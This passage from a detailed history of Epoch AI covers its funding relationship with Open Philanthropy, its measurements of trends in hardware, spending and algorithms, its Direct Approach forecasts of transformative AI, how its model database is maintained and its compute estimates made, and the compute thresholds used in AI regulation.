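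If the policy led staff to withhold results that might encourage scaling, Epoch's publications would tend to omit the most striking evidence of rapid progress. Three or more cases are too few to suggest a large bias, and Sevilla didn't describe the withheld results.

### The funder's interest in the results

Open Philanthropy had employed Cotra to write the best-known forecast based on training compute, and it now funded Epoch, which measured several of the forecast's inputs. The impact report mentions no other grant. An Open Philanthropy staff member advised Epoch and, by Sevilla's account, had worked on the foundation's own models. Open Philanthropy was also the main client of Rethink Priorities, Epoch's fiscal sponsor, which completed about a third of its roughly 60 research projects in 2022 for clients.

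The founders named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator and identified Davidson's employer, but they didn't mention the grant in the announcement. The grant may not have been final when they wrote it. Open Philanthropy listed the grant publicly, and Epoch acknowledged it in the impact report.

The foundation probably wanted to fund Epoch because Epoch could supply better data on the inputs to which Cotra had given least attention, and the foundation could use such data whatever the answer turned out to be. In February 2023 the foundation gave Epoch another $188,558 for "worldview investigations" (Open Philanthropy, *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*), its term for research into the uncertain beliefs behind its grants.

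There is no sign that Open Philanthropy tried to influence the results. The main finding, that compute was doubling every six months, came out before the June grant, though Sevilla's undated work for the foundation may have started earlier. The finding also conflicted with the foundation's own forecast, since later data from Epoch suggested that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute. This is imperfect evidence of independence, because faster growth brings transformative AI closer and makes a programme on the risks of AI look more urgent, so a funder with such a programme had little reason to resist the finding. It is more reassuring that the group published its data with an explanation of each estimate.

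Funding could have had more influence on which questions the group asked. The volunteers chose to measure compute before the grant, so the foundation didn't impose that choice, but it did pay for a group that already shared its approach. If compute turned out to be a poor guide to when AI would transform the economy, the funder, the adviser and the researchers would all have had reason to be slow to notice. The team didn't agree on the forecast itself, however. Sevilla told Henshall in 2024 that members expected transformative AI anywhere from a decade to a century away. (*TIME* had first printed the lower figure as one year, and changed it in the same correction as the date of the pause.)

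The close connection also limits how much agreement between the two organisations can prove. Epoch's count of the FLOP used to train GPT-3 is an independent check on a growth rate, because anyone can repeat the calculation. But if Epoch combined its growth rates with Cotra's estimate of how much compute is needed and arrived at a similar date, that would be little evidence that Cotra's estimate was right, because the second forecast would depend on Cotra's judgements too.

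Epoch soon decided it depended too much on one funder. It wrote in its *2023 Impact Report* that it wanted one or two more to "solidify the independence and continuity of the organization". It had applied for a grant from the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic research, and had started a sponsored project with Stanford's AI Index, which publishes an annual survey of the field. In the meantime, Open Philanthropy had given it another $6.9 million.

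## Work meant to improve forecasts of transformative AI, 2022 to 2026

Epoch spent much of its first two years measuring the growth rates that Cotra had assumed for hardware prices, spending and algorithms. It then used the results in its own forecasting model, which it tried to build without Cotra's biological comparisons.

### Prices, spending and algorithms

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* merged two older datasets into a list of 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021. It found that price-performance, measured as peak FLOP/s divided by price, doubled every 2.46 years, or grew by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year. Earlier studies had estimated anywhere from 5 to 15 years for a tenfold improvement. Cotra had assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, so the finding left her forecast unchanged but made one of its inputs better supported.

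The chips that developers actually used for machine learning improved a little faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but the list included only 26 of them. The researchers suspected that laboratories had become more willing to buy the best chips, which would produce the same pattern without faster progress in hardware. Their figures are for 32-bit numbers, so they exclude the one-off gain from switching to shorter number formats, which Epoch AI later estimated at about a factor of ten on specialised hardware. Spread over a decade, that gain would add 0.1 OOM a year and nearly double the rate.

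Spending was harder to measure, because developers rarely publish what they pay. In January 2023, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated the cost of 124 training runs from their compute:

cost = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s per dollar × utilisation rate × time in use)

Cottier assumed that every training run achieved 35% utilisation and that developers replaced their chips after two years. The cost of a run grew by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year for all systems and 0.2 for large-scale ones. The most expensive run in the data was Minerva, a Google language model from 2022, at $3.3 million. From there, spending would reach Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP, or $233 billion, in 2032 at the faster rate and in 2047 at the slower one. Cottier's own best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval from 2033 to 2062.

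The next year, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) replaced these figures with more careful estimates. It calculated the cost of each training run from the value the chips lost during the run, plus energy. Instead of the large-scale category, it used models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they were released. The cost of training these models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. That is 0.38 OOM a year (90% interval 0.29 to 0.47), almost twice the earlier estimate for the largest runs.

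The cost of each model is much less certain than the rate at which costs have grown. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The definition of cost matters even more. By the main method, GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, but the hardware would have cost $800 million to buy. For the full development of four models, including GPT-4, the researchers estimated that experiments and failed attempts raise the compute cost to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, and that research staff account for 29% to 49% of the total cost.

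*Revisiting Algorithmic Progress* (2022), by Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, found that better algorithms had reduced the compute image classifiers needed for a given result by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. Cotra had assumed roughly a third of that rate. Sevilla gave a slightly higher figure for language models in the interview with Filan, about threefold a year.

| Input | Cotra's assumption (OOM a year) | Epoch's measurement (OOM a year) |
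|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spending on the largest runs | 0.15 from 2025 | 0.38 from 2016 to 2023 |
| Algorithms | 0.10 to 0.15 | 0.4 for image models, 0.5 for language models |
| Total | About 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.0 |

At 0.9 OOM a year, a gap of eight OOM closes in nine years instead of twenty. But the two columns describe different periods, because Epoch measured a boom and Cotra was projecting what would follow it. If the cost of the largest run kept growing 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4's $40 million, it would reach Cotra's ceiling in early 2033, compared with 2048 at Cotra's rate. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how fast the boom has been and when it will end.

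### When fast growth has to stop

The group had tried to answer this in early 2022 in *Projecting Compute Trends*, now on Epoch AI's website. The researchers repeated Carey's 2018 calculation with their own growth rate to estimate how long compute could keep doubling every six months before spending outgrew the economy. They weighted three scenarios by their best guesses.

| Scenario | Time for the cost of compute to fall tenfold | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts | Weight |
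|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | Almost none | 8 years | 75% |
| Middle of the road | 7 years | 3 | 12 years | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 6 | 18 years | 5% |

Spending rises by about the same amount in all three scenarios, which differ in how much compute that money buys. In the bearish scenario, falling prices contribute 0.08 of the 0.6 orders of magnitude of compute growth a year. Spending has to contribute the other 0.52, or a little over four orders of magnitude in eight years. The other two scenarios also come to about four orders of magnitude once the extra years are subtracted. The largest runs cost a few million dollars at the time, so the researchers were in effect assuming that companies would stop increasing their spending at tens of billions of dollars per run.

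After that, growth returns to the older trend, a doubling every 20 months or so. The change is gradual. In any year, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the two trends:

growth rate = (fast rate)^w × (slow rate)^(1 − w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² ÷ (2 × (r − 2022)²))

Here t is the year and r is the "reversion date", when growth changes from fast to slow. The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. The researchers say it reaches 0.5 on the reversion date, but their formula gives 0.61, so fast growth lasts somewhat longer than they intended. In each of 10,000 simulations, they drew a reversion date at random from the weighted scenarios, estimated both growth rates from a random resampling of the data, and calculated the resulting path of compute.

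On the median path, the largest training run uses 10²⁸·⁷ FLOP in 2030 and 10³⁵·³ in 2050. Compute passes the median of Cotra's six anchors in August 2046 (95% interval June 2039 to July 2060), even if algorithms don't improve. The researchers called these figures projections rather than predictions, partly because they thought Moore's law might break down.

Another reason the later dates look too early is that the median path still grows by 0.25 OOM a year in the 2070s, while doubling every 20 months would give only 0.18. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which gives the fast trend a weight of less than 3% by 2070 even if the reversion date is as late as 2040. In the short run, the projection has been too low. It put the largest run of 2025 at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ that July, well above the limit even after allowing for half a year's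 growth.

A shortage of text could also end the trend. Later in 2022, Villalobos and colleagues projected in *Will We Run Out of ML Data?* that developers would probably use up the stock of high-quality text, such as books and edited articles, before 2026. By the time Filan interviewed Sevilla in 2024, the expected date for running out of public text was 2028.

Sevilla worked out for Filan what this meant for compute. The indexed web holds roughly 400 trillion tokens. A common rule for efficient training is 20 tokens per parameter, so that much text would suit a model with 20 trillion parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute for Grok 4. With compute growing fivefold a year, developers would reach that level in about three years, around the middle of 2028. Images and video might triple the data, which would allow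 about ten times more compute, because the model can grow along with the data.

Sevilla didn't expect data to be the tightest limit. OpenAI's models were already producing about 40 trillion tokens a year, and he thought developers would find a way to train on such text, though in some experiments, models trained on their own output had become worse. If he is wrong, compute becomes a poorer guide to progress after 2028, and forecasts that use it as their main input become less reliable.

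### From biological anchors to scaling laws

Epoch also worked on forecasting models. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence* followed Ho's summary of the biological anchors report and compared a range of published forecasts. Among the models that use detailed evidence about compute and algorithms, the team found Cotra's the most compelling. Epoch AI's summary of that model gives an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030.

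The group also built an interactive version of a model by its adviser Davidson, so that users could change the assumptions and see the effect. The model covers the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from doing a small part of human work to doing nearly all of it. Cotra had fixed the growth of spending and algorithms in advance, but in Davidson's model that growth depends on what AI can already do, because AI that automates some work makes further investment and research more productive. In 2023 Epoch began work on a successor, which it released in 2025 as GATE, a model of AI's effects on the whole economy.

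The most ambitious of these projects was the Direct Approach. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, objected that biological anchors have too many free variables and make no predictions about intermediate stages that anyone could test. They proposed to estimate the compute requirement from scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, its training data and its performance. DeepMind had published one for language models in 2022:

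loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of human text. N is the parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. More parameters and data lower the loss towards E, which no model can get below because human text isn't fully predictable.

The next step converts the loss into the number of tokens a judge must read to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. The further the model's loss is above E, the more evidence each token provides. A perfect judge who starts undecided and stops reading at 90% confidence needs about 1.76 ÷ (loss − E) tokens on average. Human judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied this number by a "slowdown factor".

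Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test its scaling law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its loss is a little over 0.2 above E, the lowest loss the law allows, so a perfect judge would need seven or eight tokens to tell its text from human text. A human expert would need about 400 tokens, or perhaps 300 words, assuming a slowdown factor of 53, the median in Epoch's model.

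Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that a model is at least as good as a person at a task if an expert can't tell their work apart. They chose the task of writing scientific papers because AI that automated science would probably be transformative. An average paper has about 5,600 tokens. Under the formulas, training a model to write text of that length that an expert can't tell from a person's would take about 10³¹ FLOP.

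Strictly, this is an upper bound, because a program can play excellent Go without playing like a person. Sevilla likewise told Filan that imitating someone's writing is harder than writing something useful. To get an estimate, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* takes the distance, in orders of magnitude, between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP, about the largest training run at the time, and cuts it by two sevenths. A bound of 10³¹ FLOP becomes an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁹. The model also lowers the probability of requirements that developers had already met, since no transformative AI had appeared.

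### The median of 2033

The interactive model projects spending, hardware and algorithms, multiplies the projections, and finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement. As in Cotra's report, spending grows more slowly as it nears a ceiling, here between 0.01% and 1.5% of the world's annual output. In June 2024, Henshall reported the result as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033.

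The median was 2036 in the version with mid-2023 inputs, and the page now shows 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Much of the difference probably comes from a change in October 2023, when Epoch raised its range for annual spending growth from 34–91% to 146–246%. The old range came from the trend for the largest runs, which was the third era in the 2022 paper, and the researchers had decided that the trend for all significant runs was a better guide. They also slightly raised the range for algorithmic progress. But the technical appendix still lists the old spending range, so it isn't clear which inputs produced the 2033 date. The 2024 cost study found growth of 140% a year at the frontier, just below the new range and far above the old one.

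The main objection to the Direct Approach is that its compute requirement still depends on guesses. Epoch took the slowdown factor and the length of text from polls of its own staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown factor were about 10 and 290, and the range for length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The scaling law magnifies this uncertainty. With DeepMind's constants, a model needs about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute to fool the same judge for ten times as long. Lowering the slowdown factor from 290 to 10 therefore raises the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude.

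Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* (2024) tested this by changing the two values in the interactive model. Its authors found none of the alternatives wildly implausible, yet some moved the median a few decades later. The scaling law is also less certain than it looked. In April 2024 Epoch AI tried to reproduce DeepMind's fit and found inconsistencies in the published data. The law also describes internet text, over a range of compute far below the range relevant to the forecast. Sevilla told Filan that the estimate holds only if scaling laws last for another ten orders of magnitude, which he called a big "if".

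Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown factor, in which people try to tell a model's text from human text and researchers compare their performance with that of a perfect judge. This is an advantage over the biological anchors, because nobody can run a comparable test of how much computation evolution performed. Until someone runs the experiment, the range for the compute requirement stays very wide. Epoch AI's 2023 impact report gives it as 10²⁷ to 10⁴¹ effective FLOP, or 14 orders of magnitude, compared with Cotra's 22. *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*, an early presentation of the idea, called it very speculative.

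### Which forecasts used the numbers

The Direct Approach model is the best-documented case of a forecast that changed because of Epoch's data. Besides adopting the higher spending growth, Epoch revised the model's range for algorithmic progress in July 2023. The earlier range, 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, came from a staff poll, and Epoch replaced it with 0.21 to 0.65, based on its study of image classifiers.

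In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Epoch's model and left everything else unchanged, which shows how much these inputs matter.

| Source of inputs | Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | Growth in spending (a year) | Median date |
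|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch, mid-2023 | 0.21 to 0.65 | 34% to 91% | 2036 |
| Tournament experts | 0.15 to 0.23 | 6% to 20% | 2052 |
| Superforecasters | 0.09 to 0.20 | 6% to 11% | 2065 |

Spending growth made the most difference. The tournament's figures are averages from 2024 to 2050, and nobody could sustain growth of 140% a year for that long, so being lower than that doesn't make them wrong. But they started too low. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Cottier and colleagues later estimated that GPT-4 had already cost more than that in 2023. Some of the forecasters had argued that training costs were stuck at around $10 million, and a published series of costs would have been useful to them.

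It might not have changed their minds about transformative AI. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of it by 2070, but they said 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. The experts said 16%, compared with 65% from the model using their inputs. The direct question set a demanding standard for transformative AI, economic growth of more than 15% in a year, but that alone probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Most of these forecasters evidently didn't believe that enough compute would by itself lead to transformative AI.

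There is less evidence from other organisations. Epoch AI surveyed people who use its work and printed some of the replies in its *2025 impact report* (2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who directs AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organisation was updating its analysis of AI timelines to guide its grants, and that Epoch's reports had been "a frequent source of parameter value estimates". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, wrote that the group had taken the recent rate of software progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, as an input to its next model of timelines and takeoff.

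These statements make it very likely that both groups used Epoch's figures. Neither specifies which number changed, its earlier value or how far the forecast moved, though Lifland's is more specific because it identifies the measure and its place in the model. Epoch AI collected both statements as testimonials and published them in a report asking for $3 million in donations. Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main funder, and Cotra and Davidson both sit on Epoch's board.

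Even a well-documented change of input wouldn't show that a forecast had become more accurate, because its accuracy also depends on the compute requirement and on whether compute is enough. Epoch's measurements of growth provide little evidence about either. Faster growth does bring the possible dates closer together. Crossing the 14 OOM of the Direct Approach takes 35 years at Cotra's 0.4 OOM a year and about 16 years at 0.9. Forecasters can therefore be much more precise about the date while knowing no more about the requirement, provided the fast growth lasts, but most of the old uncertainty returns if it ends around 2030.

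Epoch's staff didn't treat the model's output as their own view. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* used much the same trends to estimate a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043. Sevilla told Filan that he would spread his probability roughly evenly between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP, and warned against taking any exact figure very seriously.

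## What became of the spreadsheet, 2022 to 2026

All of these forecasts relied on a list of models that had to be kept up to date. In 2022 the list was still a Google Sheet. Epoch hired a data scientist, Robi Rahman, and several contractors to work on it during 2023, according to its report on that year. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* names Rahman as database manager and gives 22 January 2024 as the date the data moved from the Google Sheet to Airtable, an online database service.

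The staff made their biggest effort to add data in 2023. That October, Epoch AI announced that they had added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates in six months. The later totals in the table come from Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models*, *Inclusion* and *Records*.

| Date | Models | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 139 | The volunteers' whole list |
| July 2022 | 238 | Systems in the paper on model sizes |
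| October 2023 | Over 700 | Notable models |
| October 2024 | Over 800 | Notable models |
| June 2026 | 3,545 | All models |
| November 2026 | 3,731 | All models, 1,128 of them notable |

Most of the jump in the number of models after 2024 comes from a change in which models were counted. In July 2025 Epoch AI extended its documentation from notable models to every model it had recorded, according to its *Changelog*. That added models the staff had found while studying algorithmic progress or AI for biology. The number of notable models, which the trends are based on, grew by no more than about 40% in two years.

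Only 1,429 of the 3,731 models, or 38%, have a figure for training compute. Parameter counts are easier to find, as they were in 2021, and 64% of the models have one. Coverage is also very uneven over time. In June 2026 the database had 1,801 language models from 2018 onwards, 131 from 2010 to 2018, and only 215 models of any kind from before 2010.

### Admission and corrections

The database includes only models that have reliable documentation, learn from data, and have been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, qualifies even though it has no paper of its own. A theoretical work on similar machines is left out because it reports no trained model.

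The staff then mark a model as notable if it has over 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result or comparable historical significance. They can also mark a model as notable at their discretion. The citation threshold used to be 1,000, and Epoch AI's main database page still listed 1,000 in July 2026.

Sometime between February and October 2024, Epoch AI added training cost as another way for a model to qualify as notable. A model qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Grok 4 cost roughly $500 million to train, so the threshold is now about $5 million. The drawback is that the rule selects models by almost the same quantity that the compute trend is supposed to measure. Among obscure models, it admits only the expensive ones, which raises the recent end of the trend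 line by an amount that depends on how many models qualify on cost alone.

Since June 2024, each record's confidence label has stood for a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. When compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, those errors equal ten months, twenty months and two and a half years of growth. The volunteers of 2022 thought most of their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two.

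Anyone can propose a model through a form or report a mistake by email. Under the procedure in the 2024 guide, a staff member who finds an error comments on the cell, giving reasons and, if possible, a better value. Someone else compares the two values and updates the record. If nobody can supply a correct value, staff label the record "Wrong", which removes it from the table of notable models until someone fixes it. Staff also run spot checks, and when the guide was written, they paid outsiders who identified missing systems.

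Reviewers check that the values in new entries look reasonable, without having to repeat the calculations. For instance, they ask whether a model used far more or less compute than others from the same year. This is a sensible way to catch a misplaced decimal point, but it is more likely to miss errors that fit the trend.

Readers also can't easily find out when a number changed. The public changelog has three entries since June 2024, all about documentation or display. It doesn't explain, for example, why the compute listed for AlphaGo Zero fell 300-fold. Epoch AI publishes notes on how it reached its estimates, but it replaces the downloadable file every day, so researchers who want to reproduce a result need to keep their own copy.

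Much of the routine work is now automatic. One program searches for new releases every week, and another updates citation counts every month. A language model labels the number format that each model was trained in, with an error rate of 4% on a test set of 192 models. Epoch AI's *Database updates* explains that the staff often leave compute blank at first and return to it later.

### Companies that publish no figures

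The volunteers' methods relied on papers describing either the model or the hardware. OpenAI described neither when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that leading laboratories had become more reluctant to share such details over the previous couple of years. He understood their wish to keep useful information from competitors, but thought the stakes were high enough that the public should know how much compute a given level of capability takes.

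In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Only one developer, Inflection, had published its model's training compute. Epoch AI rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which together had made 19 of the 33. For eight models it had no numerical estimate, only an argument that the total must be above 10²⁵. Another 22 models were probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI couldn't rule them out.

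The staff estimated GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI's documentation cites this as an example of a speculative estimate. Taken literally, that label means the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice GPT-3, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, which is more than Grok 4. The true uncertainty is surely smaller, but the estimate is still too rough for its second digit to be meaningful.

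When there are not even rumours about a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores. For each benchmark (a standard test for AI models), it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute is known. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score and takes the median over all the benchmarks. Because algorithms improve over time, the staff used only comparison models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

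They tested the method on models whose compute they already knew, hiding the known values. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. The largest error was for DeepSeek-V2, which the method estimated at 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the actual figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method can't distinguish a better algorithm from more compute, so it overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models. The estimates are useless for studying how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two, and Epoch AI lets users filter them out.

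### The estimate for Gemini Ultra

Epoch AI used both kinds of evidence for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. Google disclosed that it had used its own TPUv4 chips, in groups of 4,096 spread over several data centres, but not how many groups it had used or for how long. Outside reports suggested 14 groups, or about 57,000 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 2.75 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 57,000 chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days and 4.9 × 10²⁵ in three months.

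Neither the training time nor the utilisation is known. If training took one to six months at 40% to 60% utilisation, the same chips could have performed between 1.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's central estimate from the hardware was about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A reader who checked the calculation found that the notes gave a training time of three to six months, while the code allowed for one to six. Using the range in the notes would raise the hardware estimate to about 10²⁶ FLOP.

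The other estimate came from the benchmark scores that Google published with the model. The staff extrapolated from earlier models to see how much compute it would take to reach each score. The two results looked "kind of similar", Sevilla told Filan, so Epoch AI combined them into a single estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He thought this could be off by a factor of five.

The agreement is some evidence that the two estimates are right, because a mistaken rumour about chips would not affect the test scores. It isn't strong evidence, because both estimates are so wide that they would probably overlap even if one were wrong by a factor of two or three. The two would still have looked similar if the hardware figure should have been 10²⁶ FLOP. Gemini Ultra's closeness to the six-month trend, which projects 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for December 2023, must therefore be partly luck.

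Epoch AI's own pages can disagree with each other too. The list of 33 models puts GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated the model's cost from the training cluster, because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that comes to between 9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the low end is well above the list's figure.

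### Reinforcement learning and other compute after pre-training

Language models are first pre-trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. All later training is called post-training, and it increasingly consists of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. People estimating a model's training compute could therefore ignore post-training, because leaving out about 1% makes no practical difference when the rest is uncertain by a factor of three.

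That changed in late 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. A company spending $2 million on post-training could then spend $20 million on pre-training instead of $200 million. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this with GPT-5, released in August 2025, by putting more post-training into a smaller model. GPT-5 therefore probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks.

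Reinforcement learning undermines each way of estimating training compute. Multiplying parameters by pre-training tokens and then by six leaves it out. Estimating from the hardware is also harder, because in reinforcement learning the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, though their appendix gives 1% to 10% for the latter. An estimator who doesn't know how a company divided its chip time between the two can't know which rate to apply. Benchmark scores don't help either, because a reasoning model also improves by computing for longer when it answers. For this reason, Epoch AI gave no compute figures for OpenAI's o1 and o3.

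It is also unclear what a model's training compute should include. If a large model writes the text that a smaller one trains on, the large model's compute arguably counts toward the smaller one's total. A similar question arose with the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, which the database now seems to leave out. A series that excludes those games but counts the attempts a reasoning model generates would be inconsistent, since both are much the same kind of work. The database defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, but it has a separate fine-tuning figure for only 7% of its models.

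The final training run is a small part of what developers spend. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with companies' total spending on compute for research and development.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

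These companies spent between four and ten times as much on research compute as on the runs that produced their released models. The rest went to experiments, data generation and models they never released. The margins of error are wide, especially for MiniMax, where one video model with a poorly known cost accounts for about 40% of the training total. But the database's figures clearly cover only a small share of the compute behind a model, and nobody knows whether that share has been stable.

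### The appeal for disclosure

In 2023 Epoch's staff published "Please Report Your Compute" in the *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists. They had checked the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021, and none gave its compute in unambiguous terms such as total FLOP. They asked researchers to publish the FLOP of the final training run and the number format, and said that the hardware and training time alone weren't an acceptable substitute. They also asked the makers of common machine learning software to build in a reliable FLOP counter.

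The appeal gave several reasons: other researchers could judge what it would take to repeat an experiment, it would be easier to see who can afford to train large models, and governments could require special reviews for models above a certain amount of compute.

Frontier laboratories disclosed less. A year later Sevilla described laboratories as more secretive, and by mid-2025 only one of the 33 largest models had a published compute total. It is harder to tell whether disclosure in ordinary academic papers has changed, because the large rise in the number of compute estimates in the database reflects Epoch AI's work as well as authors' openness. Only 63 of the 3,731 records include the utilisation rate by the measure Epoch AI prefers, so full reporting is still rare.

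Some new information has come from financial regulation instead. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending because they were listing shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu hoped that OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would have to do the same. But such filings report each company's spending in dollars, which someone still has to convert into FLOP per model.

### Legal thresholds

Two governments adopted compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks". President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set extra requirements for models above 10²⁶, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Henshall reported that Lennart Heim thought the database had been invaluable to policymakers working on such rules. Heim knew the policy world well, but he was also one of Epoch's founders and still had ties to it.

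Sevilla was more careful. He told Filan that he didn't know how the American officials had chosen their number, but had "a big suspicion" that they had looked at Epoch's data and seen that no model had reached 10²⁶, and that companies might plausibly try within a year or so. The numbers are consistent with that. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that much computation, and at fourfold growth a year, models would reach the threshold in 14 months. Grok-3, the first model on Epoch AI's list with an estimate above 10²⁶, came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

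The official documents that mention Epoch don't settle the question. The Dutch government's vision on generative AI and the British-commissioned international report on AI safety both cite its work, but they appeared in 2024, after the American order and the EU negotiators' deal of December 2023. A British government paper on frontier AI discussed Epoch's work in 2023, but Britain adopted neither threshold. The most suggestive link is that Epoch assisted the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, during 2023, though its annual report doesn't specify the subject. Epoch AI also reported consulting with the EU's AI Office in 2025, too late to affect the EU's threshold.

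So the claim is plausible but unproven. Officials who wanted a line just below GPT-4 needed an estimate of its compute. OpenAI hadn't published one, so Epoch's was an obvious one to use. "Please Report Your Compute" had put the figure at up to 3 × 10²⁵ in 2023. But the same rumours were available to everyone, and officials didn't need a database to choose between powers of ten.

There is better evidence that the data help in judging the thresholds after they are set. Epoch AI pointed out that with a fixed threshold, regulators have to deal with more and more models or keep raising the threshold. The data are less suited to deciding individual cases. With Sevilla's factor-of-five margin of error, training Gemini Ultra took between 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it might have only just reached the European threshold or gone well past the American one. And if GPT-5 really was more capable than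 GPT-4.5 on less compute, high training compute no longer reliably identifies the most capable models.

### The plan for 2026

In January 2026 Epoch AI announced that it would prioritize frontier models in the database, with "less intense focus on non-frontier AI development". The pace of additions since then is consistent with this. Between 13 June and late November the database grew by 186 models, about 34 a month. In 2023 the staff had added 40 language models alone each month, when developers were releasing far fewer models.

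The choice is understandable, since most users want to know about the largest models and the staff can't read everything. But the compute trend for notable models includes many ordinary systems. If the staff record fewer of them from 2026 on, growth will look faster than it was. The 2022 paper probably had the same bias. Researchers also need these smaller models to measure how far ordinary developers are behind the leaders and to study algorithmic progress. Records from the decades before 2010 will probably stay sparse, leaving little evidence for the older, slower trend.

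Epoch AI's *Overview* (2025) defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest at its release, while the description of the database's fields uses the five largest. Epoch AI dates models by their release because outsiders seldom know when training began. Sevilla thought the models companies were testing internally could be two to four times larger than released ones.

The new priority also moves effort from models that are often well documented to those whose developers disclose least. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has also studied these models indirectly, by estimating the total compute that five leading developers use (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A developer's total can put an upper limit on the size of a training run, but it doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

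## How the mission broadened, 2023 to 2026

By the time Epoch AI began to estimate how many chips each developer used, the list of models was one of its many projects. The staff also wrote mathematics tests, modelled the economy, polled the public and tracked construction sites with satellite images. During those years they also rewrote the organisation's mission.

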